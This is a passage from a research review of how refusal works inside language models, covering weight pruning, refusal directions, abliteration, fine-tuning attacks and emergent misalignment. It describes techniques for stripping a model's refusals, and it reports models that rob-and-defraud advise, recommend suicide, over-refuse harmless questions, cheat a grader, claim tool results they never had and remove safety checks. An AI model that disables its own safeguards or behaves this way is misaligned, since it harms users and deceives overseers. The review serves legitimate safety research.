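In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that a model uses to write a harmful answer when it doesn't refuse, whereas the studies above looked for what makes it refuse. Removing these weights makes a model less harmful, which is the opposite of the effect of removing refusal weights.

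They first collected harmful answers from a version of each model that had lost its refusals. For each weight W, they computed a score from the loss L, which is high when the model gives the harmful answer a low probability:

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W, averaged over the harmful answers

Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −W · ∂L/∂W, which is −I(W). Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2. Its score is −0.1, so setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less probable. The weight therefore supports that answer, whereas a weight with a positive score opposes it. Wei and colleagues had used only the size of such scores, which mixes weights that support a behavior with weights that oppose it.

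The researchers also scored every weight on ordinary instructions and protected the ones that mattered most for these. Among the rest, they set to zero the weights with the most negative scores for harmful answers. These were about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models under strong attacks. In the strictest test, they removed the model's refusals and supplied the beginning of a harmful answer. Pruning lowered the harmfulness score by 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, 95% in Qwen2.5-14B and 91% in Qwen2.5-32B, while reducing accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, by at most five percentage points. Some of the models could no longer write a coherent answer, including one that repeated a single letter when asked how to poison someone's food.

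These percentages probably overstate how well pruning works, because the researchers also used that set of requests to choose how much to prune. Under the same attack on a different set, the pruned Llama model scored 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for the unpruned one. The pruned Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46. So pruning left a good deal of harmful ability in two of the three models.

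Two checks suggest that these particular weights matter. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size from each part of the network had almost no effect on harmfulness or utility. Removing the next-ranked weights lowered harmfulness, but less than removing the top-ranked ones.

The effect carried over from one type of harm to another. The researchers scored weights using only requests of one type, such as malware, and left out any requests that overlapped with the type they would test. Pruning these weights also strongly reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for trivia questions. The effects of fine-tuning attacks also spread across types of harm. A shared way of producing harmful answers could contribute to this, along with a shared way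 of refusing.

The pruned weights support harmful answers, but some of them evidently also keep a model from refusing harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones. After pruning, the Llama model refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models mostly still answered, but often apologized first.

Pruning didn't erase the knowledge behind the answers either. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to give harmful answers, although some of these answers had the right format but no usable content. The pruned models could still recognize and explain harm.

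Orgad and colleagues also compared where refusal weights and the weights behind harmful answers sit in the network. Pruning refusal weights in just five to seven neighboring layers had the same effect as pruning them in every layer. In the Llama model these were layers 11 to 15 of 32, and each Qwen model had a similarly narrow band. The weights behind harmful answers had no such band. The researchers had to prune them in half of Llama's layers to get the full effect, and in the Qwen models even half wasn't enough. Refusal therefore seems to pass through a narrow part of the network, while the weights that produce harmful answers are few but spread out.

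### Factual knowledge as a control

Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, because if it could remove any ability from a model, its success in removing harmful answers would not show anything special about them. They took 1,000 TriviaQA questions, scored each weight by how much it supported the model's answers, and pruned different amounts of weights while again protecting those that matter for ordinary instructions. For each amount, they measured accuracy on the questions and harmfulness under attack.

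Pruning for harmful answers sharply reduced the models' ability to write them before factual accuracy fell much. Pruning for facts reduced both at about the same rate, and the relationship was roughly linear. All three models showed this pattern. The paper plots the curves but doesn't tabulate them, so the exact ratio between the two losses is hard to state.

Orgad and colleagues suggest that factual recall and many other abilities depend on the same general language circuits. This would explain why fine-tuning rarely destroys knowledge by accident and why unlearning damages knowledge of related subjects. It would also fit the idea that safety training adds something separate to a model whose knowledge is spread throughout the network.

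The comparison is not entirely fair, because a useful harmful answer needs facts, and the harmfulness score is higher for answers with specific, relevant information. A model that has forgotten much of what it knew should therefore score lower, even if the facts could be removed without harming its other abilities. To find out whether factual knowledge can be removed separately, researchers would have to test abilities that need few stored facts, such as following a format or summarizing a given text.

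The trivia questions also cover a broader range than the harmful answers, including history, sport and geography. A closer match to harmful answers would be one body of knowledge, such as virology, with the rest of biology as the part to keep. Finally, the experiment compares facts with harmful answers, not with refusals. Orgad and colleagues say only that the method can't separate everything, and that abilities other than harmful answering may also be separable.

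### How safety training changes the weights

Orgad and colleagues next asked whether harmful answers depend on separate weights from the start. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by at most five points. In the middle column, the attack supplied only the beginning of a harmful answer. In the right-hand column, the researchers had also removed the model's refusals, a test they ran only on the versions trained to follow instructions.

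| Version | Refusals in place | Refusals removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After pretraining | 37.1% | – |
| After mid-training | 46.4% | – |
| After training on long texts | 70.4% | – |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After preference training | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

In the pretrained model, pruning couldn't reduce harmful answers much without also removing facts, but by the end of training it could reduce them almost completely. The right-hand column shows that after fine-tuning on example answers, pruning mainly made the model refuse more, and the reduction shrank when the model couldn't refuse. After preference training with DPO, most of the reduction remained even when the model couldn't refuse. With a budget of ten points instead of five, the last two versions reached 94.1% and 95.6%.

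Other models show a similar contrast. In the strict test, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 12.2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. Pretrained Qwen models already showed strong separation, but they also refused many requests, so their pretraining text may have included examples of safe behavior. None of these comparisons is controlled. Each stage of OLMo-3's training differs from the last in both data and method, so Orgad and colleagues can't say whether the safety content or the preference training itself caused the change.

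If safety training made the ability to write harmful answers depend on a small set of weights that matter little for anything else, it did more than change how answers begin. This can be consistent with the finding of Qi and colleagues that later tokens barely change, because the two studies measured different things. Two models can give the same probabilities to the later words of a harmful answer while using different weights to compute them. Preference training could therefore leave a model able to write the whole answer but change which weights that ability depends on.

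### Objections to a single location

The idea of a single refusal direction has not held up well. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarizes, found that many directions can control refusal in the same model. These directions form a cone, which Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, write as all the combinations

α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + … + αₖbₖ, with every α at least zero

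where b₁ to bₖ are basic directions at right angles to each other. With k = 2, b₁ and b₂ would each control refusal, and so would every mixture of the two. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found would then be one of infinitely many. Directions at right angles can also still interact, because later layers may combine them, so geometry alone can't show that two refusal mechanisms are independent.

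*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related ones resembled each other more than the rest. But pushing the model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and wrongly refusing more harmless ones. The paper explains this with a core of internal features that all the refusals share, plus features that shape the style of each kind. Removing directions left several refusal components in place, which may be why abliterated models often still refuse some requests.

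The shared core doesn't seem to be specific to harm. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions whose answers the model can't know. They built 213 sets of matched questions. In one template, the user asks how to find a phone number, and the target is either fictional or both real and sensitive. Each question had a close variant that the model should answer. They computed a direction for each kind of refusal from the differences between the refused and answered versions.

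The directions for safety refusals and for refusals due to lack of knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, measured at the layer where they matched best. A similarity of 1 would mean the same direction, and two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0. A classifier that Son and colleagues trained on safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that a model first commits to refusing, and that later layers determine whether it does so for lack of knowledge or for safety.

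If much of the refusal direction represents declining in general, then removing it takes away a general way of saying no, which is weak evidence that the model has lost an aversion to harm. But each direction also has a distinct part, and Son and colleagues link the part specific to safety refusals to representations of safety and policy.

According to Orgad and colleagues, Ponkshe and colleagues (2026) found no linear subspaces of the weights (sets containing every combination of certain directions of change) that cleanly separate safety from everything else. This finding counts against the stronger claim that safety has a place of its own in the network, but it doesn't strictly contradict the pruning results. There may be a set of individual weights whose removal disables refusals even if every subspace that affects safety also affects other abilities.

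### What fine-tuning does to these directions

When fine-tuning removes refusals, it could weaken the signal to refuse or stop the rest of the network from responding to it. Asif and Amiri followed the refusal cone of Llama-3.1-8B while they trained the model on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated the cone less and less, and the cone itself moved away from its original position. They also measured how much of each training update changed the model's activations along the cone:

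interference = |part of the update inside the cone's subspace| / |whole update|

This share and the attack success rate both rose during training. Asif and Amiri conclude that fine-tuning damages the internal structure behind refusals rather than merely bypassing it. But all these measures changed together, so the experiment can't show which change caused the loss of refusals.

Other evidence suggests that part of the old mechanism survives, at least after milder training. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took models that others had fine-tuned on ordinary medical, legal or financial data and edited their weights, without any training, to strengthen the original model's refusal direction. In a medical version of Llama-2-7b-chat, this lowered the success rate of an automated prompt attack from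 31% to 4%. Strengthening the refusal direction extracted from the medical model itself lowered it only to 25%.

The later layers of the fine-tuned model still responded to the original direction, which fits the idea that fine-tuning weakens the signal but leaves much of what depends on it intact. But the medical model already refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so this test mostly measures resistance to attacks. To show that the same is true of the ten-example attacks, Chhabra and colleagues would need to test a model that had lost its refusals through harmful training.

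### Compact but entangled

Most of this evidence fits together if refusal is compact but entangled. That would mean a small edit can disable it, but the same directions and weights also affect other behavior, such as declining questions the model can't answer, and ordinary training changes them too.

Because refusal is compact, an attacker who has the weights can find a direction or a band of layers to disable without knowing what else it does. Refusal is harder for a developer to protect because it is entangled with other behavior. If it had its own weights, freezing them might preserve it, but Wei and colleagues found that freezing doesn't work. If refusal shares directions with ordinary behavior, training a model to write lists or solve math problems can accidentally weaken it, as has happened in experiments with harmless data.

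Compactness may have little to do with harm. Łucki and colleagues undid an unlearning method by removing one direction per layer, so the unlearning had also made only a compact change. Perhaps most behavior that a model learns in brief, late training is compact. The factual knowledge in Orgad and colleagues' control came mainly from pretraining, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of what a model learned from the effect of when it learned it.

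The compactness of refusal also doesn't show that it is disconnected from the model's understanding of harm. The refusal direction could carry the result of a broad judgment about consequences. Removing it would then stop that judgment from affecting the answer, much as cutting the wire to a smoke alarm's siren silences the siren while the sensor keeps working. The direction could also carry a simple reaction to alarming words. One small edit would stop the refusals in either case, so the size of the edit is no evidence of how much understanding the refusals depend on.

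## Whether a model that no longer refuses still recognizes harm

A fine-tuned model that writes a phishing email on request might still recognize that the email would hurt someone, or it might no longer distinguish such requests from ordinary ones. Researchers have tested this by looking for signs of harm recognition that don't depend on refusal, such as patterns in a model's activations and its answers to direct questions about a request. The patterns mostly remain after a model stops refusing, but the answers often get worse.

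### Two positions in the prompt

A chat model receives each request inside a fixed template of special tokens, the last of which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template, just before the answer begins. The model has read the whole request at both positions. Arditi and colleagues had looked for the refusal direction only at tokens after the request.

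Leaving out the template's closing tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 98% to 81.3% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B. Part of the refusal seems to form only as the model reads these tokens.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so Zhao and colleagues used exceptions to separate harmfulness from refusal. They collected harmful requests that each model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to sever one's employment with a company. For each layer, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for answered harmless requests, then checked which average the exceptions were closer to. At the end of the request, the exceptions grouped on average by whether they were harmful, but at the end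 of the template they grouped by whether the model had refused them.

The researchers turned the first measurement into a score, which they call the model's belief of harmfulness:

belief = (1/L) Σₗ [ cos(hₗ, μₗ harmful) − cos(hₗ, μₗ harmless) ]

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l for the last token of the request, μₗ is a cluster center, and L is the number of layers. A layer with a similarity of 0.8 to the harmful center and 0.7 to the harmless center contributes 0.1. A positive average means the request looks more like the harmful examples than the harmless ones.

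For the requests on which the model behaved incorrectly, the table gives the percentage that the sign of this score classified correctly.

| Requests | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, but the model refused | 100.0 | 78.5 | 91.6 |
| Harmful, but the model accepted | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Harmful, with an added string of characters that defeats refusal | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
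| Harmful, reworded to be persuasive | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Harmful, inside a manipulative template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

Llama-2 fits the idea of a model that recognizes harm and complies anyway, but the other two models fit it less well. Of the harmful requests that Qwen2 accepted, 45% scored as harmless, so Qwen2 may have answered many of them because its activations didn't mark them as harmful. Persuasive rewording also seems to work partly by making a request look harmless to the model, whereas the added strings mostly suppress the refusal.

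This score measures similarity to a particular set of examples, so calling it "belief" is generous. On a set of texts that OpenAI uses to test content moderation, the Qwen2 score flagged only 21.5% of the sexual material. After the researchers added about 50 examples of that kind to the harmful cluster, it flagged 94.1%. A shared style may also have helped the score place the refused harmless requests correctly, because they came from the same test set as some of the requests used to compute the harmless center.

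### Changing the judgment without changing the refusal

To show that the model uses this information, Zhao and colleagues changed its activations. They computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the two centers at the end of the request, and a refusal direction the same way at the end of the template. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Yet adding either one made Llama-3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Because both directions could cause refusals, the researchers couldn't tell from refusals alone whether the directions did different things.

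The researchers designed a test in which recognizing harm and refusing call for opposite words. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. An unaltered model answers "No" to a harmless request. If a direction makes the request seem more harmful to the model, the answer should change to "Certainly". If it only makes the model more likely to use the words of a refusal, the answer should stay "No".

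Adding the harmfulness direction flipped the model's answer, while adding the refusal direction generally didn't. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" (harmful) to "No" (harmless), while subtracting the refusal direction left it unchanged. For harmless requests, subtracting the refusal direction tended to make the model answer "Certainly". If the refusal direction represented the model's estimate of harm, subtracting it should have had the opposite effect.

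The harmfulness direction, by contrast, made the models refuse when answering a request and say "Certainly" when answering a question about the request. A direction that only made one kind of word more likely couldn't do both. This is the best evidence in the study that the models had a representation of harm and used it.

The comparison between the directions is slightly uneven. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token, including those of the question and the template. They also had to word the question differently for different models, because the smaller ones sometimes answered the original request instead.

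The representation of harm also seems more detailed than that of refusal. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. The researchers also tried to make hateful or violent requests look harmless. The category's own direction changed all the answers to "No", as did the direction for adult content, but the direction for political campaigning changed only 32%. If many specific judgments of harm feed into one general refusal mechanism, an attack on that mechanism would remove refusals in every category and could leave the judgments intact.

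### What stays after fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to accept harmful requests it hadn't seen in training. Its belief score for those requests hardly changed, however many examples they used.

Even the refusal direction partly survived. The researchers recomputed it from the harmful requests the model now accepted. When they added it to harmless requests, the model still refused many of them, though slightly fewer after training on more examples. This fits the view that fine-tuning overrides refusals more than it erases them. Asif and Amiri, by contrast, found that the refusal cone moved away from its original position during such training.

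An unchanged score shows that harmful requests still produce activations like those they produced before, but not that the fine-tuned model still uses them. Zhao and colleagues report the question-and-answer test only for the original models, so we don't know whether a fine-tuned model would also answer "Certainly" when asked if a request could cause harm.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. They fine-tuned three models used for programming on 300 harmful examples each, and the attack success rate on harmful cybersecurity requests reached 97% to 98%. For every layer, they trained a linear probe to separate 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones, and measured how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one. In the late layers, the result stayed above 0.97 after fine-tuning, nearly the same as before, while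 guessing would give 0.5.

Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each version of a model, and they point out that this shows only that the information can still be read from the model. A probe might also pick up on vocabulary, since harmful and harmless requests about computer security probably use somewhat different words. A probe given only word counts would have been a useful comparison. If it had also scored 0.97, the original result would be little evidence of harm recognition.

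The same study found that a fine-tuned model can begin an answer with a refusal and then give harmful content anyway. A fine-tuned Qwen model did this for 83 of 110 harmful requests. By contrast, starting the answer with words like "I apologize" was enough to make even a purely pretrained Llama model mostly safe.

### Lower ratings of harm

Russinovich and colleagues had Gemma3-12B-It rate the harmfulness of 100 varied requests from Sorry-Bench on a scale from 0 (completely harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful). They did the same with a version whose refusals they had removed by reinforcement learning on a single request.

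They didn't simply record the digit that the model wrote. At the point where the rating should appear, the model gives every digit i some probability p(i), and the researchers computed the expected rating:

E = Σ i · p(i), for i = 0 to 9

In an invented example, a model gives 9 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.2, so the expected rating is 4.5 + 2.4 + 1.0 = 7.9. If training changes the probabilities to 0.2 for 9, 0.2 for 8, 0.4 for 5 and 0.2 for 2, the expected rating falls to 1.8 + 1.6 + 2.0 + 0.4 = 5.8. This measure is more sensitive than the written digit because it can change even when the most likely digit stays the same.

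The average rating of the 100 requests fell from 7.97 to 5.96. The attacked model rated 93% of the requests lower than the original model did and 3% higher, and ratings fell across categories. Russinovich and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack changed the model's general notion of harmfulness.

The formula could also explain the lower rating. It gives a true average only if the probabilities of the ten digits add up to 100%. Suppose the attacked model put 25% of its probability on starting to carry out the request, and divided the other 75% among the digits in the same proportions as before. Its expected rating would fall from 7.97 to 5.98 without any change in its judgment. Russinovich and colleagues don't mention correcting for this. They also used no harmless requests, so they can't rule out that the attack made the model give lower numbers for everything. And a model that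 rates every harmful request two points lower might still rank them in the same order.

In a separate experiment on Gemma2-9B-It, the researchers examined the activations behind refusal. They identified the four main directions that separated harmful from harmless requests at one layer, in both the original model and the attacked one. The mean angle between these two four-dimensional subspaces was 29.2 degrees, where 0 would mean that they coincide and 90 that they are at right angles. The researchers call this a significant rotation, but the subspaces are still close, since two random subspaces of this size in a space of thousands of dimensions would be almost at right angles.

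They also tested the subspaces' effect on refusal with 42 harmful requests, all of which the original model refused. Removing the original subspace left 12 refusals, while removing the attacked model's left 26. Replacing the original subspace with the attacked model's left 20. The attacked model's subspace therefore still affected refusal, but less than the original one. Some of the mismatch between the subspaces may be noise, since the researchers estimated the directions from only 62 harmful and 100 harmless requests. A second estimate from the original model, using different requests, would have shown how large an angle to expect by chance.

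### Single and double dissociation

An intervention that impairs one ability and spares another produces a single dissociation. This shows that the spared ability can work without whatever was lost, but both abilities may still depend on the same thing, with one needing more of it. For example, a weak battery can stop a car's starter while the radio still works, because the starter needs far more current, even though both draw on the same power supply.

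A double dissociation adds a case with the opposite pattern, such as a second car with a blown radio fuse and a working starter. Differences in demand can't explain both cars, so each device must depend on something the other doesn't need, though they may still share a battery.

The fine-tuned models of Zhao and colleagues and of Tian and colleagues no longer refuse, but their signs of harm recognition are intact. These results are single dissociations, so refusing and recognizing harm could still rely on the same representation if refusing requires a stronger signal, or if the tests of recognition are too easy to reveal a partial loss.

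Orgad and colleagues also looked for the opposite pattern. They pruned models for one ability at a time and then tested the others. To test detection, they asked the models whether a request was harmful, yes or no, using both harmful requests and harmless counterparts. To test explanation, they asked why a request was harmful and had another model rate the answer from 1 to 5. They pruned refusals in two ways, with the method of Wei and colleagues and with a method of their own that removes about 2,600 times fewer weights.

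| Model and pruned ability | Refuses harmful requests | Calls harmful requests harmful | Calls harmless requests harmful | Explanation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unpruned | 85% | 99% | 2% | 4.6 |
| Harmful answers | 99% | 100% | 32% | 4.2 |
| Refusal, Wei and colleagues' method | 11% | 99% | 63% | 3.8 |
| Refusal, smaller edit | 6% | 99% | 39% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unpruned | 100% | 99% | 0% | 5.0 |
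| Harmful answers | 100% | 90% | 8% | 3.9 |
| Refusal, Wei and colleagues' method | 19% | 18% | 12% | 2.4 |
| Refusal, smaller edit | 4% | 63% | 0% | 3.7 |
| Detection | 81% | 0% | 0% | 4.5 |

Models that had lost much of their ability to write harmful answers could still refuse, and they could mostly detect and explain harm. But when asked to explain why a request was harmful, they refused almost every time, and Qwen also refused 91% of the yes-or-no questions. For these models, the detection and explanation results in the table come from tests in which the researchers supplied the beginning of the reply to get past these refusals. Llama also began to call about a third of the harmless requests harmful.

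Orgad and colleagues report that pruning models to remove harmful answers left them refusing at least as much as before, while pruning to remove refusal left them able to write harmful answers. This supports the view that separate components produce harmful answers and refusals. It doesn't settle whether refusal is also separate from harm recognition, the question that fine-tuning attacks raise.

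The refusal rows of the table suggest that edits that remove refusal also impair a model's recognition of harm. After pruning with the method of Wei and colleagues, Qwen called only 18% of harmful requests harmful. It said that a request about pirating software was harmful because "pirate software" is ambiguous, and that a request about building a network of hijacked computers was harmful because the project would be expensive. The smaller edit also lowered detection, to 63%, but didn't change the model's accuracy on trivia questions, so general damage can't easily explain the loss. Llama made the opposite mistake and called many harmless requests harmful, so the edits didn't simply teach the models to answer "no" when asked whether a request is harmful.

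In the last row, Qwen called no request harmful after pruning for detection, yet still refused 81% of the harmful ones. This would complete a double dissociation between refusal and recognition if the model had lost its ability to recognize harm. That is doubtful, because it could still explain harm well, at least when the researchers supplied the start of its answer. It may instead have lost the ability to answer "yes". Its average on six tests of reading and reasoning fell from 0.66 to 0.51, and at least one of those tests consists of yes-or-no questions. In Llama, the researchers couldn't remove detection without also ruining the model's other abilities, and they conclude that its detection of harm is entangled with basic language processing.

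### Moral judgments after abliteration

Abliteration, the removal of a single refusal direction from a model, seems to leave moral judgment intact. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested models from three families before and after abliteration. Probes for moral content in the activations stayed perfectly accurate in all three. In one model, refusals on a mix of borderline and harmful requests fell from 25% to zero, while its score on 48 forced choices between moral options changed by about one scenario (0.73 versus 0.75). Only a tenth of the refusal direction's length lay in the part of the activations that represented moral content.

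These results are weaker than they look, because a probe that is already perfect can't reveal a small loss and the model had refused only a quarter of the requests before the edit. In one of the three families, the edit only halved the refusals. Still, the forced choices required the model to give a judgment, so they are evidence that a model's answers about right and wrong can survive the edit along with its activations.

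An earlier study, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), suggests that refusals can hide moral preferences. Researchers asked models whom to save in unavoidable accidents, and many declined to choose. After the researchers steered four open models away from refusing, the models' choices matched those of human respondents more closely. This doesn't show that the models' preferences stayed the same, because there was little from before the edit to compare them with.

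### Do the findings conflict?

The belief score hardly moved in one study, while the harm rating fell by two points in another. Both results can be correct if the measures capture different things. The belief score is computed from activations at the end of the request, before the model begins to form an answer. The rating depends on everything the model does afterwards, including the steps that the attack changed, so a model could register harm as before and still give a low rating.

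The belief score may also be too coarse to show a change because it averages over all layers. If the harm signal halved in the last four of 32 layers and stayed the same elsewhere, the average would drop by only about 6%, assuming the layers contribute equally. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by probing each layer separately, and they found that the late layers were still informative.

The training also differed. Zhao and colleagues had their model imitate compliant answers, whereas Russinovich and colleagues rewarded a model for its own compliant answers. Neither method directly trains how the model judges a request, but either might make it compliant in one of two ways. The model could stop acting on signs of harm, or it could stop recognizing requests as harmful. The second change would lower the rating and, if it began early enough in the network, the belief score too. The models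 differed too, with one study using Llama and Qwen and the other Gemma. The pruning results show that even Llama and Qwen can react in opposite ways to the same edit.

The studies suggest that whether a model still appears to recognize harm depends mostly on how recognition is measured. All three studies that applied internal measures to harm or moral content found that recognition persisted. Models' stated judgments got worse after the one-request attack and after pruning for refusal, though not after abliteration. But no study has applied both kinds of measure to the same fine-tuned model.

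To decide between these explanations, researchers could train one copy of a Gemma model to stop refusing by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, until both complied equally often. They would then compute the belief score and the harm rating for both copies on the same requests, and repeat the experiment with a Llama model. If the harm rating fell in every version but the belief score did not fall in any, the attacks would have changed how the models rate harm without changing whether they recognize it. If both measures fell only after reinforcement learning, the type of training would matter. If both fell only in Gemma, the effect would depend on the model.

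For a reliable rating, the researchers should divide by the total probability of the ten digits and include harmless requests. They should also reverse the scale half the time, with 9 meaning harmless, to catch a new preference for low numbers. Testing a version trained equally long on harmless tasks would show how much fine-tuning alone changes the ratings. Finally, they could add the original model's harmfulness direction to the attacked model. If the stated rating rose, the attacked model would still be using information about harmfulness when it answers.

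### Predicting consequences

None of these tests requires a model to predict what would happen if someone carried out the request. A model can label a request harmful because it contains the word "malware", and a probe can classify it as harmful for the same reason. Researchers do not appear to have directly measured how well a model predicts consequences before and after removing its refusals. The claim that attacked models still understand the consequences of what they help with rests on their general knowledge scores, their ability to label harm, and isolated examples.

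*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) comes closest to a prediction test. It had original and abliterated models make economic bets on whether things would go up or down. The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words that express uncertainty, although the paper reports that finding as exploratory. No version showed real skill at the task, so the edit seems to have made the models more optimistic without changing their ability. The study didn't test whether this optimism extends to accidents and injuries. If it does, an abliterated model could retain every relevant fact about a danger and still underestimate how likely it was.

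*Read the Scene, Not the Script* offers a way to build a better test, using requests that sound more or less dangerous than they are. A user might describe a murder in a crime novel and ask how long bread dough keeps, or cheerfully describe spring cleaning and ask about mixing two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas. A consequence-blind model, which judges requests by how they sound, would treat the first as dangerous and the second as safe. The paper uses these requests to study safety-trained models, but they would be just as useful for comparing a model before and after it loses its refusals.

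The test would ask the model to predict what will probably happen, to whom and how soon, instead of asking it for help. Researchers would check the answer against known facts. Some questions should be unrelated to harm, such as whether the dough will rise, so that researchers don't mistake a general decline in prediction for a loss of concern about harm. Others should ask for probabilities, to detect the kind of optimism found in the betting study. The earlier example of the sleeping one-year-old would work well, because the request contains no alarming words. If an attacked model predicted a quiet evening, researchers would need the original model's answer before blaming the attack, because the original may have missed the danger too.

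## Whether losing refusals changes how a model behaves otherwise

If a model refuses harmful requests because it is averse to causing harm, losing that aversion should also affect what it does when nobody asks it to do harm. It might suggest fraud to a user who needs money, or delete records that someone still needs. If refusal is a habit separate from any such aversion, a model could lose it and otherwise behave as before.

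### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that after fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This became known as emergent misalignment, and a paper in *Nature* followed in 2026. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training set as 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples hadn't asked for anything harmful, unlike those in a typical attack on refusals.

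Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers. After training, they tested the models on 44 questions from Betley and colleagues. In one, the user asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, and in another, the user says they are bored. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

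Training on incorrect answers in any of the subjects made the model misaligned, but training on correct answers didn't, so fine-tuning by itself wasn't the cause. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained only on bad car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The original GPT-4o began with freelance work. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

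### A model that never learned to refuse

These experiments show that narrow training can change a model's behavior broadly. They don't show whether losing refusals has the same effect, because the training data taught bad behavior directly. A better test would use a model that complies with harmful requests but was not trained on bad advice.

For internal evaluations, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults and dangerous instructions, and left refusals out of its later training data. Wang and colleagues scored 7% of this model's answers as misaligned, and these fell into a few narrow areas. A model that gave misaligned answers every time on three of the 44 questions, and never on the others, would get about the same score. If a general aversion to harm came from refusal training, the model should have given malicious answers to all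 sorts of questions.

The 7% of answers that were misaligned are still serious, because about half of them recommended suicide to a user with an ordinary personal problem. Most of the others were reckless instructions or unprompted insults. The model had learned to produce these kinds of content on request, so training a model to comply may make it produce the same content unasked. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised the score to as much as three times its original level, but the misaligned answers were mostly of the same kinds.

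This model never had refusals, so it is an imperfect stand-in for one that has lost them. An attacked model is trained further, which could disturb its other behavior too. However, Orgad and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues for the similar observation that complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment seem to be distinct.

A low score on the 44 questions also doesn't rule out other changes. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on programming tasks with a grader that it could fool, and by the end it was cheating about 80% of the time. It scored 0% on the 44 questions, but it had become more likely to claim results from tools it couldn't use and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. A model trained to comply could have changed in similar ways and still scored low on the 44 questions.

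Wang and colleagues also trained the version of GPT-4o without refusals on incorrect advice, and it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version did after the same training. Refusal training did little to prevent the misalignment, and it apparently isn't what normally keeps GPT-4o from suggesting bank robbery to someone short of money.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. When the researchers rewarded two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the other. They suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own answers. So safety training may sometimes help prevent misalignment as well as teach refusals. This comparison is less clean, though, because the version without safety training still refused some kinds of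 request.

### Pruning for emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues, who had found a small set of weights that models use to write harmful answers, also looked for weights behind emergent misalignment. They used three training sets: bad medical advice, bad advice about extreme sports, and risky financial advice. For each one, they scored weights by how much they supported the answers of a model already trained on it. They then set at most 0.01% of the weights to zero in a fresh copy of the original model before training that copy on the bad advice.

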